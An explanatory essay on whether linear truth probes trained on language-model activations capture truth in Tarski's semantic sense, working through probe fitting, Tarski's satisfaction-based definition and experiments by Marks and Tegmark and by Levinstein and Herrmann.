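# Do linear truth probes on language models find truth in Tarski's sense?

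## What a truth probe is and what it is claimed to show

A linear truth probe is a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only the numbers a language model computes while processing them. Researchers fit the probe on statements they already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and then test it on new ones. It often does well, and several groups have concluded that language models represent truth. In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave a definition under which a sentence is true because of what its words stand for. Sorting statements well does not by itself show that a probe finds truth in that sense.

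The question arose from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). Without using labelled examples, Burns, Ye and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activations that could be used to answer yes-no questions, and they took it as a step towards finding the model's own representation of truth. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presented classifiers trained on labelled statements and argued that models represent truth and falsehood internally.

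### From a sentence to an activation

The models in these studies are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A stack of layers then updates every vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions. The attention step takes a weighted sum of information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current vector. The feedforward step, a small network that works on one position at a time, then adds a second term:

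new vector = old vector + attention term + feedforward term

The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 coordinates. If each word of "The city of Paris is in France." is one token, the sentence has eight tokens with the full stop, so the layers produce 256 activations, which contain about a million numbers in total. A truth probe usually takes one of those activations, most often the one over the full stop.

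Probes read activations at the end of a statement because information in these models flows only forward. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give the example "The earth is round" in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The activation over "The" can contain nothing about "earth" or "round", because attention never reaches later positions. Only activations at the end of the statement could encode whether the whole of it is true. It is less clear whether to use the last word or the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations over the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" group together whether they are true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both positions, saw little difference, and used the last word.

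Two other papers give independent evidence that language models store summaries of earlier text at punctuation marks. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction for positive and negative feeling in film reviews. Deleting it everywhere removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from commas alone. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. Across several families of models, determiners and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

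This pattern does not hold in every model, though. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) set activations to zero in three models they had trained to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. The full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. A probe that fails at the full stop may therefore have missed information that the model stores elsewhere. The layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities in early layers, but could separate true from false sums only in much later ones.

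### Fitting the probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method, for neural networks in general, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

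A score above 0.5 counts as "true". The list of weights w is a vector, so it gives a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation along w raises its score, and moving it at right angles to w doesn't change it. Poulis and colleagues define the truth direction at a layer as w. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a direction along which true and false statements separate.

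Linear probes are deliberately simple. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that if a weighted sum is enough to sort the statements, the information was easy to extract. Azaria and Mitchell instead used a nonlinear classifier, a neural network with three hidden layers, which had more capacity to work out part of the answer itself.

There are two common ways to choose w. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to bring the scores closer to the labels. The penalty is −log p for a true statement with score p and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so it rises steeply for confident mistakes. The other method calculates w directly, by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones.

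In an invented example, a model has activations with only two coordinates and is given four statements. The two true statements have activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 3). The two false ones have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives w = (3, 1). Setting b = −13 puts the dividing line halfway between the two means.

| Statement | Label | Activation | w·x + b | Score |
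|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (4, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (6, 4) | 9 | 0.9999 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (1, 1) | −9 | 0.0001 |
| Tokyo is in France. | false | (3, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |

Suppose "Rome is in Italy." produces the activation (5, 2). Its weighted sum is 3×5 + 1×2 − 13 = 4, which gives a score of 0.98, so the probe classes the sentence as true.

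Logistic regression gives a different direction on the same four points. When a straight line can separate the two groups, logistic regression tends towards the line with the widest margin. Here that makes w proportional to (1, −1), so the probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives 2 for both true statements and 0 for both false ones. The two probes agree about Rome but disagree about a new activation at (4, 4), which the difference of means scores as true (0.95) and logistic regression classifies as false.

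In the example, switching from a Paris sentence to the matching Tokyo sentence always adds (2, 2). Logistic regression sorts the statements better because its direction, (1, −1), is the only one that ignores this change of topic. But the difference of means, (3, 1), is exactly the step from "Paris is in Japan" to "Paris is in France", and no multiple of (1, −1) equals that step. Marks and Tegmark describe this kind of geometry and prefer the difference of means as a guess at the direction in which a model represents truth, partly because shifting activations along it usually changed their models' answers more. To sort statements of the same kind as the training data, they add a correction for the spread of the points.

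Different methods can find nearly the same direction or quite different ones. In the example, the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only 0.45. For sentiment in the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, Tigges and colleagues measured 0.99. Referring to "the" truth direction of a model therefore assumes that the methods agree, which has to be checked in each case.

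### Truth value and truth condition

The truth value of a sentence is whether it is true or false. Its truth condition is what has to be the case for it to be true. "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" have the same truth value but different truth conditions, because if snow were black, only the first would be false. Someone who reads no Hungarian could use an answer key to correctly label Hungarian sentences as true or false without knowing what any of them meant.

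A probe is in a similar position, because it returns only a score. In the two-dimensional example, the activations (5, 2) and (4, 5) both score 0.98, so we can't tell them apart by score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reduces 4,096 coordinates to a single number. The activation may well contain a lot of information about snow or grass, and a different probe might recover some of it, but the truth score leaves it out. Even a probe that was right about every English sentence would give us only truth values.

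Strictly, a truth probe learns to predict the labels in a dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann stress that these labels match the statements' truth values only where the people who made the dataset got them right. Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts, for example, includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is debatable at best. The labels also stand for different things in different studies. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial factual statements. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions, and say that the set does not cover everything "truth" can mean.

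### Three things "the model represents truth" can mean

The most modest claim is that a probe's scores match truth values. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, on topics left out of its training. Li and colleagues found that probes on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model were about 40% more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's written answers. Results like these establish that information about truth values can be extracted from a model, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his opinions.

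A stronger claim is that the model has an internal state that functions as a judgement of whether a statement is true and affects the model's later computation. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model that tracks truth will predict text better, since a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas a text with the true version is more likely to move on to other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and much later came to separate true from false statements along a line, which lowered its prediction error. This demonstrates one way a truth direction can arise in a toy setting. Ravfogel and colleagues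 also report supporting experiments on pretrained models, but say it is unclear how such directions arise in large models.

Philosophers have tried to say what a pattern of activations needs, beyond correlating with truth, to count as a model's judgement. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Harding: the pattern must carry information about a property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains why accuracy cannot be enough. Any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, but correlation alone does not make a variable represent anything.

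To test whether a model uses a direction found by a probe, researchers usually change an activation partway through a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues shifted activations along truth-related directions in Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, and its truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions clearly affect the output, but it is less clear that the model uses them to judge what is true. The benchmark also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and Li and colleagues report that stronger shifts made the answers less helpful, so a direction for caution could produce some of the same gain.

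Either the matching claim or the verdict claim can be true while the other is false. A probe's scores can match truth values even if the model doesn't use what the probe extracts, as in the uncle example. And a model with many misconceptions could have a functioning inner verdict that is often wrong, so a probe that found it would match the labels poorly.

The strongest claim is that the model reaches its verdict from what the parts of the sentence stand for, whereas the other two claims do not concern how it reaches that verdict. Whether the strongest claim is true is the Tarskian question. Under Tarski's definition, "Paris is in France" is true because the thing "Paris" names is located in the thing "France" names. Tarski defines truth using satisfaction, a relation between objects and the formulas that hold of them.

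To see why it is separate, suppose a model has memorised a long list of statements, each with a verdict of true or false, and looks up every statement it receives. With a good enough list, a probe on this model would be highly accurate. If the model's output depended on the verdict it looked up, it would also pass the intervention test. But the word "Paris" would contribute to its verdict on "Paris is in France" only as part of the memorised statement, just as the letter P does. Beckmann and Queloz mention a similar machine, Ned Block's "Blockhead", which seems intelligent because it has stored a reply to every input. They argue that findings about the internals of real models make it increasingly hard to believe that those models work this way, but their argument concerns models in general and does not settle how models reach verdicts on truth.

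## How Tarski's definition builds truth from names and predicates

Tarski published his definition of truth in 1933, in a Polish monograph whose English title is *The Concept of Truth in Formalized Languages*, and explained it less formally in 1944. The definition uses a short set of rules to cover infinitely many sentences, whereas a memorised list of verdicts covers only the sentences on it. Some of the rules specify what each name refers to and what each predicate applies to, and the rest specify how a longer expression depends on the shorter ones inside it.

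### What a definition of truth has to imply

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, wanted to make precise an idea he found in Aristotle, that a sentence is true when things are as it describes them. He started from one example:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

This looks empty because the same words appear twice, but they do different jobs. On the left, the quotation marks turn them into a name for an English sentence. On the right is the sentence itself, which is about snow. Tarski notes that a letter-by-letter description of the sentence would serve equally well as its name, and then nothing seems to repeat. The same happens when the sentence belongs to another language:

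"A hó fehér" is true if and only if snow is white.

This line states the truth condition, which an answer key to Hungarian sentences leaves out. A statement of this form is called a T-sentence. Tarski regarded each T-sentence as a partial definition of truth that covers only one sentence.

In this example, we define truth for sentences of Hungarian, the object language, and state the definition in English, the metalanguage. Tarski kept the two apart because of the liar paradox. If a language has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, someone can write a sentence s in it that amounts to "s is not true". The T-sentence for s is then "s is true if and only if s is not true", which is a contradiction. Tarski used this reasoning to prove his undefinability theorem, that a rich enough language cannot contain an adequate definition of its own truth.

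The metalanguage therefore has to be stronger than the object language. It must contain a translation of and a name for every sentence of the object language, as well as logical words such as "if and only if". Tarski also wanted it to have no undefined words about meaning or reference, because he thought these needed explaining as much as "true" did.

The 1933 monograph turns these demands into a test called Convention T, which Corcoran and Weber quote in full in *Tarski's Convention T*. An adequate definition has to imply a T-sentence for every sentence of the object language, and also that only sentences are true. The English edition then calls the second requirement "not essential", which Corcoran and Weber think conflicts with much else that Tarski wrote.

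Any two definitions of truth that satisfy Convention T apply to the same sentences. Suppose one defines the word "true-A" and the other defines "true-B". The first implies that "Lyon is in France" is true-A if and only if Lyon is in France, and the second implies that it is true-B if and only if Lyon is in France. So the sentence is true-A exactly when it is true-B, and the same reasoning works for every other sentence. But the two definitions can still differ greatly in how they determine which sentences are true, and Convention T gives no basis for choosing between them.

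### Why a list is not enough

If a language has only finitely many sentences, a list of T-sentences is an adequate definition of truth. In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski imagines a language with exactly 1,000 sentences. If the first sentence is "Snow is white", then a sentence is true if it is the first on the list and snow is white, or it is the second and its corresponding condition holds, and so on through the thousandth. Speaks (2005), in *Tarski's theory of truth*, points out that Tarski found nothing incorrect in such a definition, but the method doesn't work for every language.

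Suppose a language has the names "Paris", "Lyon", "Tokyo", "France" and "Japan" and the predicates "is a city" and "is in". It has five simple sentences with "is a city" and 25 with "is in", if we count oddities like "Paris is in Paris", so 30 T-sentences would cover them. But if "and" can join any two sentences into a new one, there is no longest sentence, and the list of T-sentences never ends. A definition is a sentence of the metalanguage, so it must be finite and can't list them all.

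In a 1933 passage that Speaks quotes, Tarski rejected the idea of stating the pattern as a single generalization: for every p, "p" is true if and only if p. A quotation works like a single word, so we can no more replace the letter inside it than we can replace the "t" in "true". Read strictly, the formula is about the letter p. Some philosophers have since defended special quantifiers that can bind variables inside quotation marks, but philosophers disagree about whether those quantifiers already presuppose the notion of truth.

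Tarski's solution was to define truth recursively. A recursive definition covers the simplest cases directly and defines each more complicated case in terms of simpler ones.

### The clauses for a toy language

Tarski's main example in 1933 was a small language about classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), the language had no names and only one predicate, which meant that one class is included in another. Field's *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972) gives clauses for a language that does have names. The clauses below adapt Field's to the five places, with "some" where Field has "all".

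Besides its names and predicates, the toy language has the variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the words "not", "and" and "some". A term is a name or a variable. A predicate combined with terms makes an atomic formula, such as "Lyon is in France" or "x₁ is a city". From any formulas F and G we can build three kinds of longer formula: not F, (F and G), and some xₖ F, which means F holds of at least one thing xₖ. A variable is free when no "some" governs it. A sentence is a formula without free variables, so "x₁ is in France" is a formula but not a sentence.

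The language is about places on Earth, but it has no names for most of them. A sequence is an infinite ordered list of places, which may repeat. Its first entry is assigned to x₁, its second to x₂, and so on. In Field's phrase, the variables act as "temporary names" for the entries. The lists are infinite only so that there is an entry for every variable a formula might contain. "x₁ is in x₂" depends only on the first two entries.

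Reference:

- "Paris" refers to Paris, "Lyon" refers to Lyon, "Tokyo" refers to Tokyo, "France" refers to France, and "Japan" refers to Japan, whatever the sequence.
- Relative to a sequence s, the variable xₖ refers to the kth entry of s.

Satisfaction of atomic formulas:

- A sequence s satisfies a term followed by "is a city" if and only if what the term refers to, relative to s, is a city.
- A sequence s satisfies two terms joined by "is in" if and only if what the first term refers to, relative to s, is in what the second refers to.

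Satisfaction of longer formulas:

- s satisfies not F if and only if s does not satisfy F.
- s satisfies (F and G) if and only if s satisfies F and s satisfies G.
- s satisfies some xₖ F if and only if at least one sequence that differs from s in the kth entry at most satisfies F.

Truth:

- An expression is true if and only if it is a sentence and every sequence satisfies it.

Order matters in a sequence, so one that begins Lyon, France satisfies "x₁ is in x₂", but one that begins France, Lyon does not. The words "it is a sentence" in the truth clause exclude formulas with free variables, which cannot be true or false. One such formula is "not (x₁ is a city and not x₁ is a city)", which every sequence satisfies because nothing both is and isn't a city.

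The clauses for longer formulas explain satisfaction in terms of satisfaction, which a strict definition is not allowed to do. Tarski showed how to remove this circularity. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, a sequence satisfies a formula if and only if some relation obeys all the clauses and holds between the sequence and the formula. The word "refers" is easier to remove. Speaks replaces it with a list: a name refers to an object if the name is "Paris" and the object is Paris, or the name is "Lyon" and the object is Lyon, and so on through the names. The definition then contains no words about meaning, although Field objects that such a list does not explain what connects a name to the thing it names.

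### Two truth conditions, step by step

The clauses should now yield a T-sentence for every sentence of the toy language. "Lyon is in France" is the easy case.

1. By the truth clause, the sentence is true if and only if every sequence satisfies it.
2. By the clause for "is in", a sequence satisfies it if and only if what "Lyon" refers to is in what "France" refers to.
3. By the clause for names, "Lyon" refers to Lyon and "France" refers to France. So a sequence satisfies the sentence if and only if Lyon is in France.
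4. That condition doesn't mention the sequence. Either every sequence meets it or none does.
5. So "Lyon is in France" is true if and only if Lyon is in France.

"Some city is not in France" takes more work. In the notation of the toy language it becomes:

some x₁ (x₁ is a city and not x₁ is in France)

1. A sequence satisfies "x₁ is a city" if and only if its first entry is a city.
2. It satisfies "x₁ is in France" if and only if its first entry is in France.
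3. By the clause for "not", it satisfies "not x₁ is in France" if and only if its first entry is not in France.
4. By the clause for "and", it satisfies the whole formula in brackets if and only if its first entry is a city and is not in France.
5. By the clause for "some", it satisfies the full sentence if and only if we can put some place or other in its first entry and get a sequence that satisfies the formula in brackets. We can do that if and only if there is a place that is a city and is not in France.
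6. Again the condition no longer depends on the sequence we began with, so every sequence meets it or none does. The sentence is true if and only if some city is not in France.

Three sequences show how this works out in the actual world. Only their first entries matter.

| First entry | x₁ is a city | x₁ is in France | not x₁ is in France | formula in brackets | full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
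| Lyon | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Tokyo | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Japan | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The sequence that starts with Lyon fails the formula in brackets but satisfies the full sentence, because we may replace Lyon with Tokyo. The same replacement works for every other sequence, so the last column never varies.

You need to know some geography to fill in the table, but not to derive the two T-sentences. The derivations would be the same even if Lyon were in Japan.

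The clauses also show how much one word contributes. We can add the name "Rome" just by specifying that it refers to Rome, and the old clauses then give truth conditions for infinitely many new sentences. If we change "Paris" to refer to the town of Paris in Texas, "Paris is in France" becomes false. Every sentence containing "Paris" gets a new truth condition, and all other sentences keep theirs.

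### Why the definition goes through satisfaction

For a language with only names, predicates, "not" and "and", Tarski could have defined truth directly, because "not" and "and" apply to sentences that already have truth values. Not F is true if and only if F is not true, and (F and G) is true if and only if both F and G are.

This doesn't work for "some". Removing "some x₁" from the sentence about cities leaves "x₁ is a city and not x₁ is in France", which is neither true nor false because x₁ doesn't stand for anything in particular. Compound sentences are built from simpler formulas, but not always from simpler sentences, and Tarski gives this as his reason for defining satisfaction first. The clause for "some" can then use the set of sequences that satisfy the formula instead of a truth value.

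Splitting "Some city is not in France" into the smaller complete sentences "Something is a city" and "Something is not in France" changes its meaning. If every city on Earth were in France, both smaller sentences would still be true, because Paris is a city and Japan is not in France, but the original would be false. The original requires a single thing to meet both conditions, and the truth values of the smaller sentences don't determine whether one does.

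We could also try replacing the variable with names. On this approach, "Some city is not in France" is true because "Tokyo is a city and not Tokyo is in France" is true. As Speaks observes, this works only when everything has a name. "Some city is in neither France nor Japan" is true because of cities such as Rome, which the toy language doesn't name. Paris and Lyon are in France, Tokyo is in Japan, and France and Japan aren't cities, so all five sentences we get by putting in names are false. Tarski also objects that it would be circular to define satisfaction in terms of the truth of such sentences, because the aim is to define truth in terms of satisfaction.

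Tarski's definition is compositional, in the sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Which sequences satisfy a compound formula depends only on how the formula is put together and which sequences satisfy its immediate parts, not on how those parts are worded. If the toy language had "Nippon" as a second name for Japan, swapping one name for the other would never change a sentence's truth value.

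### What the definition leaves open

Tarski's definition gives no procedure for finding out what is true. Tarski's example is the geometrical statement that the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point. From the definition we learn only that the statement is true if they always do and false if they don't. To find out which, we have to do geometry. The definition also doesn't settle when anyone is entitled to assert that snow is white. Tarski thought that realists, idealists and empiricists could all accept it and still disagree with one another.

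Tarski's definition gives truth conditions for every sentence, but hardly any truth values without further facts about the world. A truth probe does almost the opposite, classifying sentences as true or false without giving their truth conditions. A probe therefore can't be the same thing as Tarski's definition. When we ask whether a probe is Tarskian, we must be asking about the language model it is applied to, and that question can mean two things.

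On the process reading, the model's computation has the same structure as Tarski's clauses. One state represents what "Lyon" refers to and another represents what "is in" applies to. The model combines them into a truth value for "Lyon is in France", then uses that value to compute the truth values of sentences that add "not" or "and". No network can carry out the clauses literally, because there are infinitely many sequences to check. But a computation can still have the same pattern of dependence as the clauses, just as a person can add up a bill correctly without consulting the axioms of arithmetic.

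On the content reading, the clauses belong to the theory that correctly describes what the model's states are about. A state has the content that Lyon is in France because one aspect of it stands for Lyon, another for France, and a third for the relation of being in. Glanzberg (2014), in *Representation and the Modern Correspondence Theory of Truth*, notes that Tarski's machinery can apply to thoughts as well as sentences, provided the thoughts have enough structure for the reference of their parts to determine the truth of the whole. A probe's score is a single number, so it has no such structure. If anything in the model has Tarskian content, it is the activations used to compute the score, or the earlier activations that produced them.

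A program can follow Tarski's clauses even if nothing inside it determines what its names refer to. Suppose a program stores Paris, Lyon, Tokyo, France and Japan as the numbers 1 to 5. It stores "is a city" as the set 1, 2, 3 and "is in" as the pairs (1, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 5), and it applies rules for "not", "and" and "some" over the five numbers. Its computation follows the clauses closely. But the same numbers and pairs would also describe three files on a computer, two in one folder and one in another, and nothing inside the program makes the number 2 stand for Lyon rather than a file.

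Tarski held that his definition applies exactly only to languages whose vocabulary and grammar are fully specified. We can apply it to a natural language such as English only approximately, by replacing part of that language with a fully specified one that differs from it as little as possible. This is easier for many truth-probe datasets because their sentences follow a few fixed patterns. For example, the toy language would need only two more names to express "The city of Baghdad is in China."

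Ambiguous names are a bigger problem, because Tarski assumed that an expression's form fixes its sense. "Paris" can refer to a city in France or a town in Texas. Field proposes applying the clauses to particular utterances instead of sentence types, so that what "Paris" refers to depends on who is using it and when. This suits language models, because an activation also belongs to one occurrence of a word in one text.

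### Four requirements for a Tarskian probe

The four conditions below are a reconstruction from the clauses of Tarski's definition, since Tarski set none for classifiers or neural networks. Someone else might divide the definition differently. Each condition describes something the definition does that a model might or might not do.

The match requirement, that the probe assign the right truth values, comes from Convention T, which settles which sentences are true, given the facts. The requirement covers every sentence of the language, not only the kinds in the training data. Strictly, Convention T also rules out calling anything true that isn't a sentence, whereas a linear probe returns a score for any activation, including one from "Is Lyon in France?" or a shopping list. This failing is minor because we can restrict the probe to sentences, just as Tarski noted we can do for a definition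 with the same fault.

The recursion requirement is that the parts of a compound sentence determine the model's verdict on the whole. If its verdict on "Lyon is in France" changes from true to false, its verdict on "It is not the case that Lyon is in France" should change from false to true. For "not" and "and", verdicts on complete sentences are enough. For "some", as in "Some city is outside France", the model also needs something that plays the role of satisfaction, because it has to track whether the same thing is both a city and outside France.

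The parts requirement is that names and predicates have semantic values of their own. "Lyon" should make the same contribution to "Lyon is in France" as to "Lyon is a city" and "Tokyo is in Lyon". Recursive clauses for "not" and "and" don't guarantee this. Speaks builds up Tarski's definition in stages, and at one stage these clauses are in place while truth for the simple sentences is still a plain list. A model that worked this way would handle compounds of listed sentences correctly, but it would not use the names inside the simple sentences to determine whether those sentences are true.

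The reference requirement is that those semantic values be things in the world. In Tarski's clauses, "Lyon" refers to the city itself, not to an idea of Lyon or to the set of contexts in which the word tends to occur. Glanzberg treats such relations between words and the world as the basis of a modern correspondence theory, on which truth depends on what our words refer to and what those things are like. Deflationists, who hold that calling a sentence true adds nothing substantial to asserting it, don't think reference can provide that basis. The program with the numbered places meets the parts requirement, but whether it meets the reference requirement depends on what, if anything, connects its numbers to cities.

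A thinker can meet the other three requirements but not the match requirement. Someone who believes that Lyon is in Japan is wrong about Lyon, but the name still refers to the city, and the person may reason well from the mistake.

The opposite case is a lookup table, such as the memorised list of statements and verdicts. It meets the match requirement for the sentences it lists if its entries are correct, but it fails the other three requirements. The verdict on "not Lyon is in France" is a separate entry, so changing the entry for "Lyon is in France" does not change it. "Lyon" has no value of its own, so nothing inside the sentence refers to the city.

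The lookup table resembles Tarski's definition for the language of 1,000 sentences, since both treat each sentence separately. But Tarski's list gives the condition under which each sentence is true, while the table only labels each sentence "true" or "false". If a treaty gave Lyon to Japan tomorrow, Tarski's list would still be correct, and "Lyon is in France" would be false under it. The table would still return "true" until someone changed the entry.

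The toy language has too many sentences for a model to store a truth value for each in a table. With repeats allowed, there are 30¹⁰ ways, or about 590 trillion, to join ten of its thirty simple sentences with "and" in a fixed order of brackets. A model with eight billion weights, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has no room for that many separate entries. If it reliably judged such sentences correctly, it would have to be using some rule for "and", but it could still be looking up the thirty simple sentences, as in the intermediate stage that Speaks describes. A new name would help to test whether it is. Suppose we tell the model, in a single sentence, that "Velm" is another name for Lyon. If it has a value for "Lyon" that it can give to "Velm", it can then judge "Velm is in France" and "Velm is in Japan", whereas a table would need a new entry for each.

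## Whether probes pick out truth or something that accompanies it

Of the four requirements, match looks the easiest to test, since we can give a probe new statements and count its mistakes, but other properties accompany truth in ordinary statements. A true sentence about a city is usually also probable text, widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that tracked one of these properties would do well on such sentences and go wrong on others, so it would fail the match requirement, which covers every sentence.

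### Truth and probable text

In a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, Marks and Tegmark tried to separate truth from the most obvious of these alternatives, the probability of the text. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Marks and Tegmark's main datasets follow fixed templates. One places cities in countries, one translates Spanish words into English, and two compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Others negate the city and translation statements with "not", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". To make false city statements, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise a probe might have succeeded just because sentences ending in "China" were usually true. They also tested their probes on three messier datasets from earlier papers.

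Truth correlates with the probability that the 70B model gives the text at .85 for the plain city statements and .95 for the Spanish translations. On those statements alone, a truth probe and a probability probe would be hard to tell apart. Negation makes the correlation negative, at −.63 for city statements and −.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

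Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset, called "likely", from 10,000 passages of nonfactual text. Each passage ends with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on these passages learns to separate probable from improbable text, without any true or false labels. It was accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on sets where probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better across the datasets, so they were not simply measuring probability.

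The transfer results support the same conclusion. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons in the 13B and 70B models. With each of three fitting methods, the probes sorted the Spanish translations into true and false with more than 95% accuracy. Knowing which of two numbers is larger doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so whatever the two kinds of statement share must be fairly abstract.

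Transfer also improved when the training data included statements and their opposites. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a property they call close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so the property accompanies truth in sentences like "Beijing is in China" and falsehood in sentences like "Beijing is not in China". Training on both kinds of sentence stops the probe from relying on it. Smaller models seem to depend more on such properties. In the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false "larger than" statements is opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so a probe that fits one kind gets the other backwards. In the 70B model, the direction is the same for both.

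### What the interventions showed

To find where a model stores information about a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and the words "This statement is:". They then replaced individual activations with those from a run where the prompt said "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". This moved the answer towards TRUE when the replaced activation was over the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. They thought the activations over the end of the statement most likely represent its truth value.

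They then shifted these activations along the directions their probes had found. They added the direction when a Spanish translation was false and subtracted it when the translation was true. The outcome measure is the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the normalized effect is

(difference after the shift − usual difference for false statements) / (usual difference for true statements − usual difference for false statements)

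Suppose the difference is usually 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. These are the results for the 13B model, with directions calculated as differences of means:

| Text used to find the direction | False made to look true | True made to look false |
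|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | .85 | .97 |
| City statements only | .77 | .90 |
| Likely and unlikely nonfactual text | .70 | .54 |

The first row is the best result for this model and good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. But the direction in the last row, which came from merely probable text and sorts true from false statements poorly, still moved the answers more than half of the way. So changing a model's answers about truth by shifting along a direction doesn't show that the direction represents truth.

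Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations can change the model's answers even when the probe misclassifies statements. One explanation is that the probe's direction overlaps with the one the model uses to decide between TRUE and FALSE. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model answers TRUE when the first is positive and FALSE when it is negative. A probability probe that adds the two coordinates and classes a positive sum as true would be wrong about a false statement at (−1, 3) and a true statement at (1, −3). But adding (2, 2), which lies along the probe's direction, moves the false statement to (1, 5), and the model then answers TRUE.

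Another explanation is that the model partly judges translations by how probable they are. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the .95 correlation may be responsible, but they list the result among those they could not explain. They ran the interventions only on affirmative translations. Negated translations would be a better test, because a model that relied on probability would have to treat high probability as evidence against truth, whereas a simple overlap of directions should still push the answer towards TRUE.

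The result also depends on the fitting method. Logistic regression on the same probable and improbable text gave a direction with almost no effect (.05 and .08). In the 70B model, the difference-of-means direction from that text was much less effective at making true statements look false (.27) than the one from city statements and their negations (.95).

### Two probes that failed on "not"

Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is nonlinear, but it learns from labels like a linear probe. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on several topics and tested it on scientific facts, then on negations of those facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a further test, they added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to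 the training data. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been roughly 50% accurate.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training with other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The pattern was similar for statements about companies. Accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%, and training on negated facts raised it only to 57–63%.

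An accuracy of 37% is worse than random guessing, and reversing every verdict would raise it to 63%. The classifier had found something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Close association between the concepts in a sentence would fit this pattern, since "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" still puts the earth, the sun and orbiting together.

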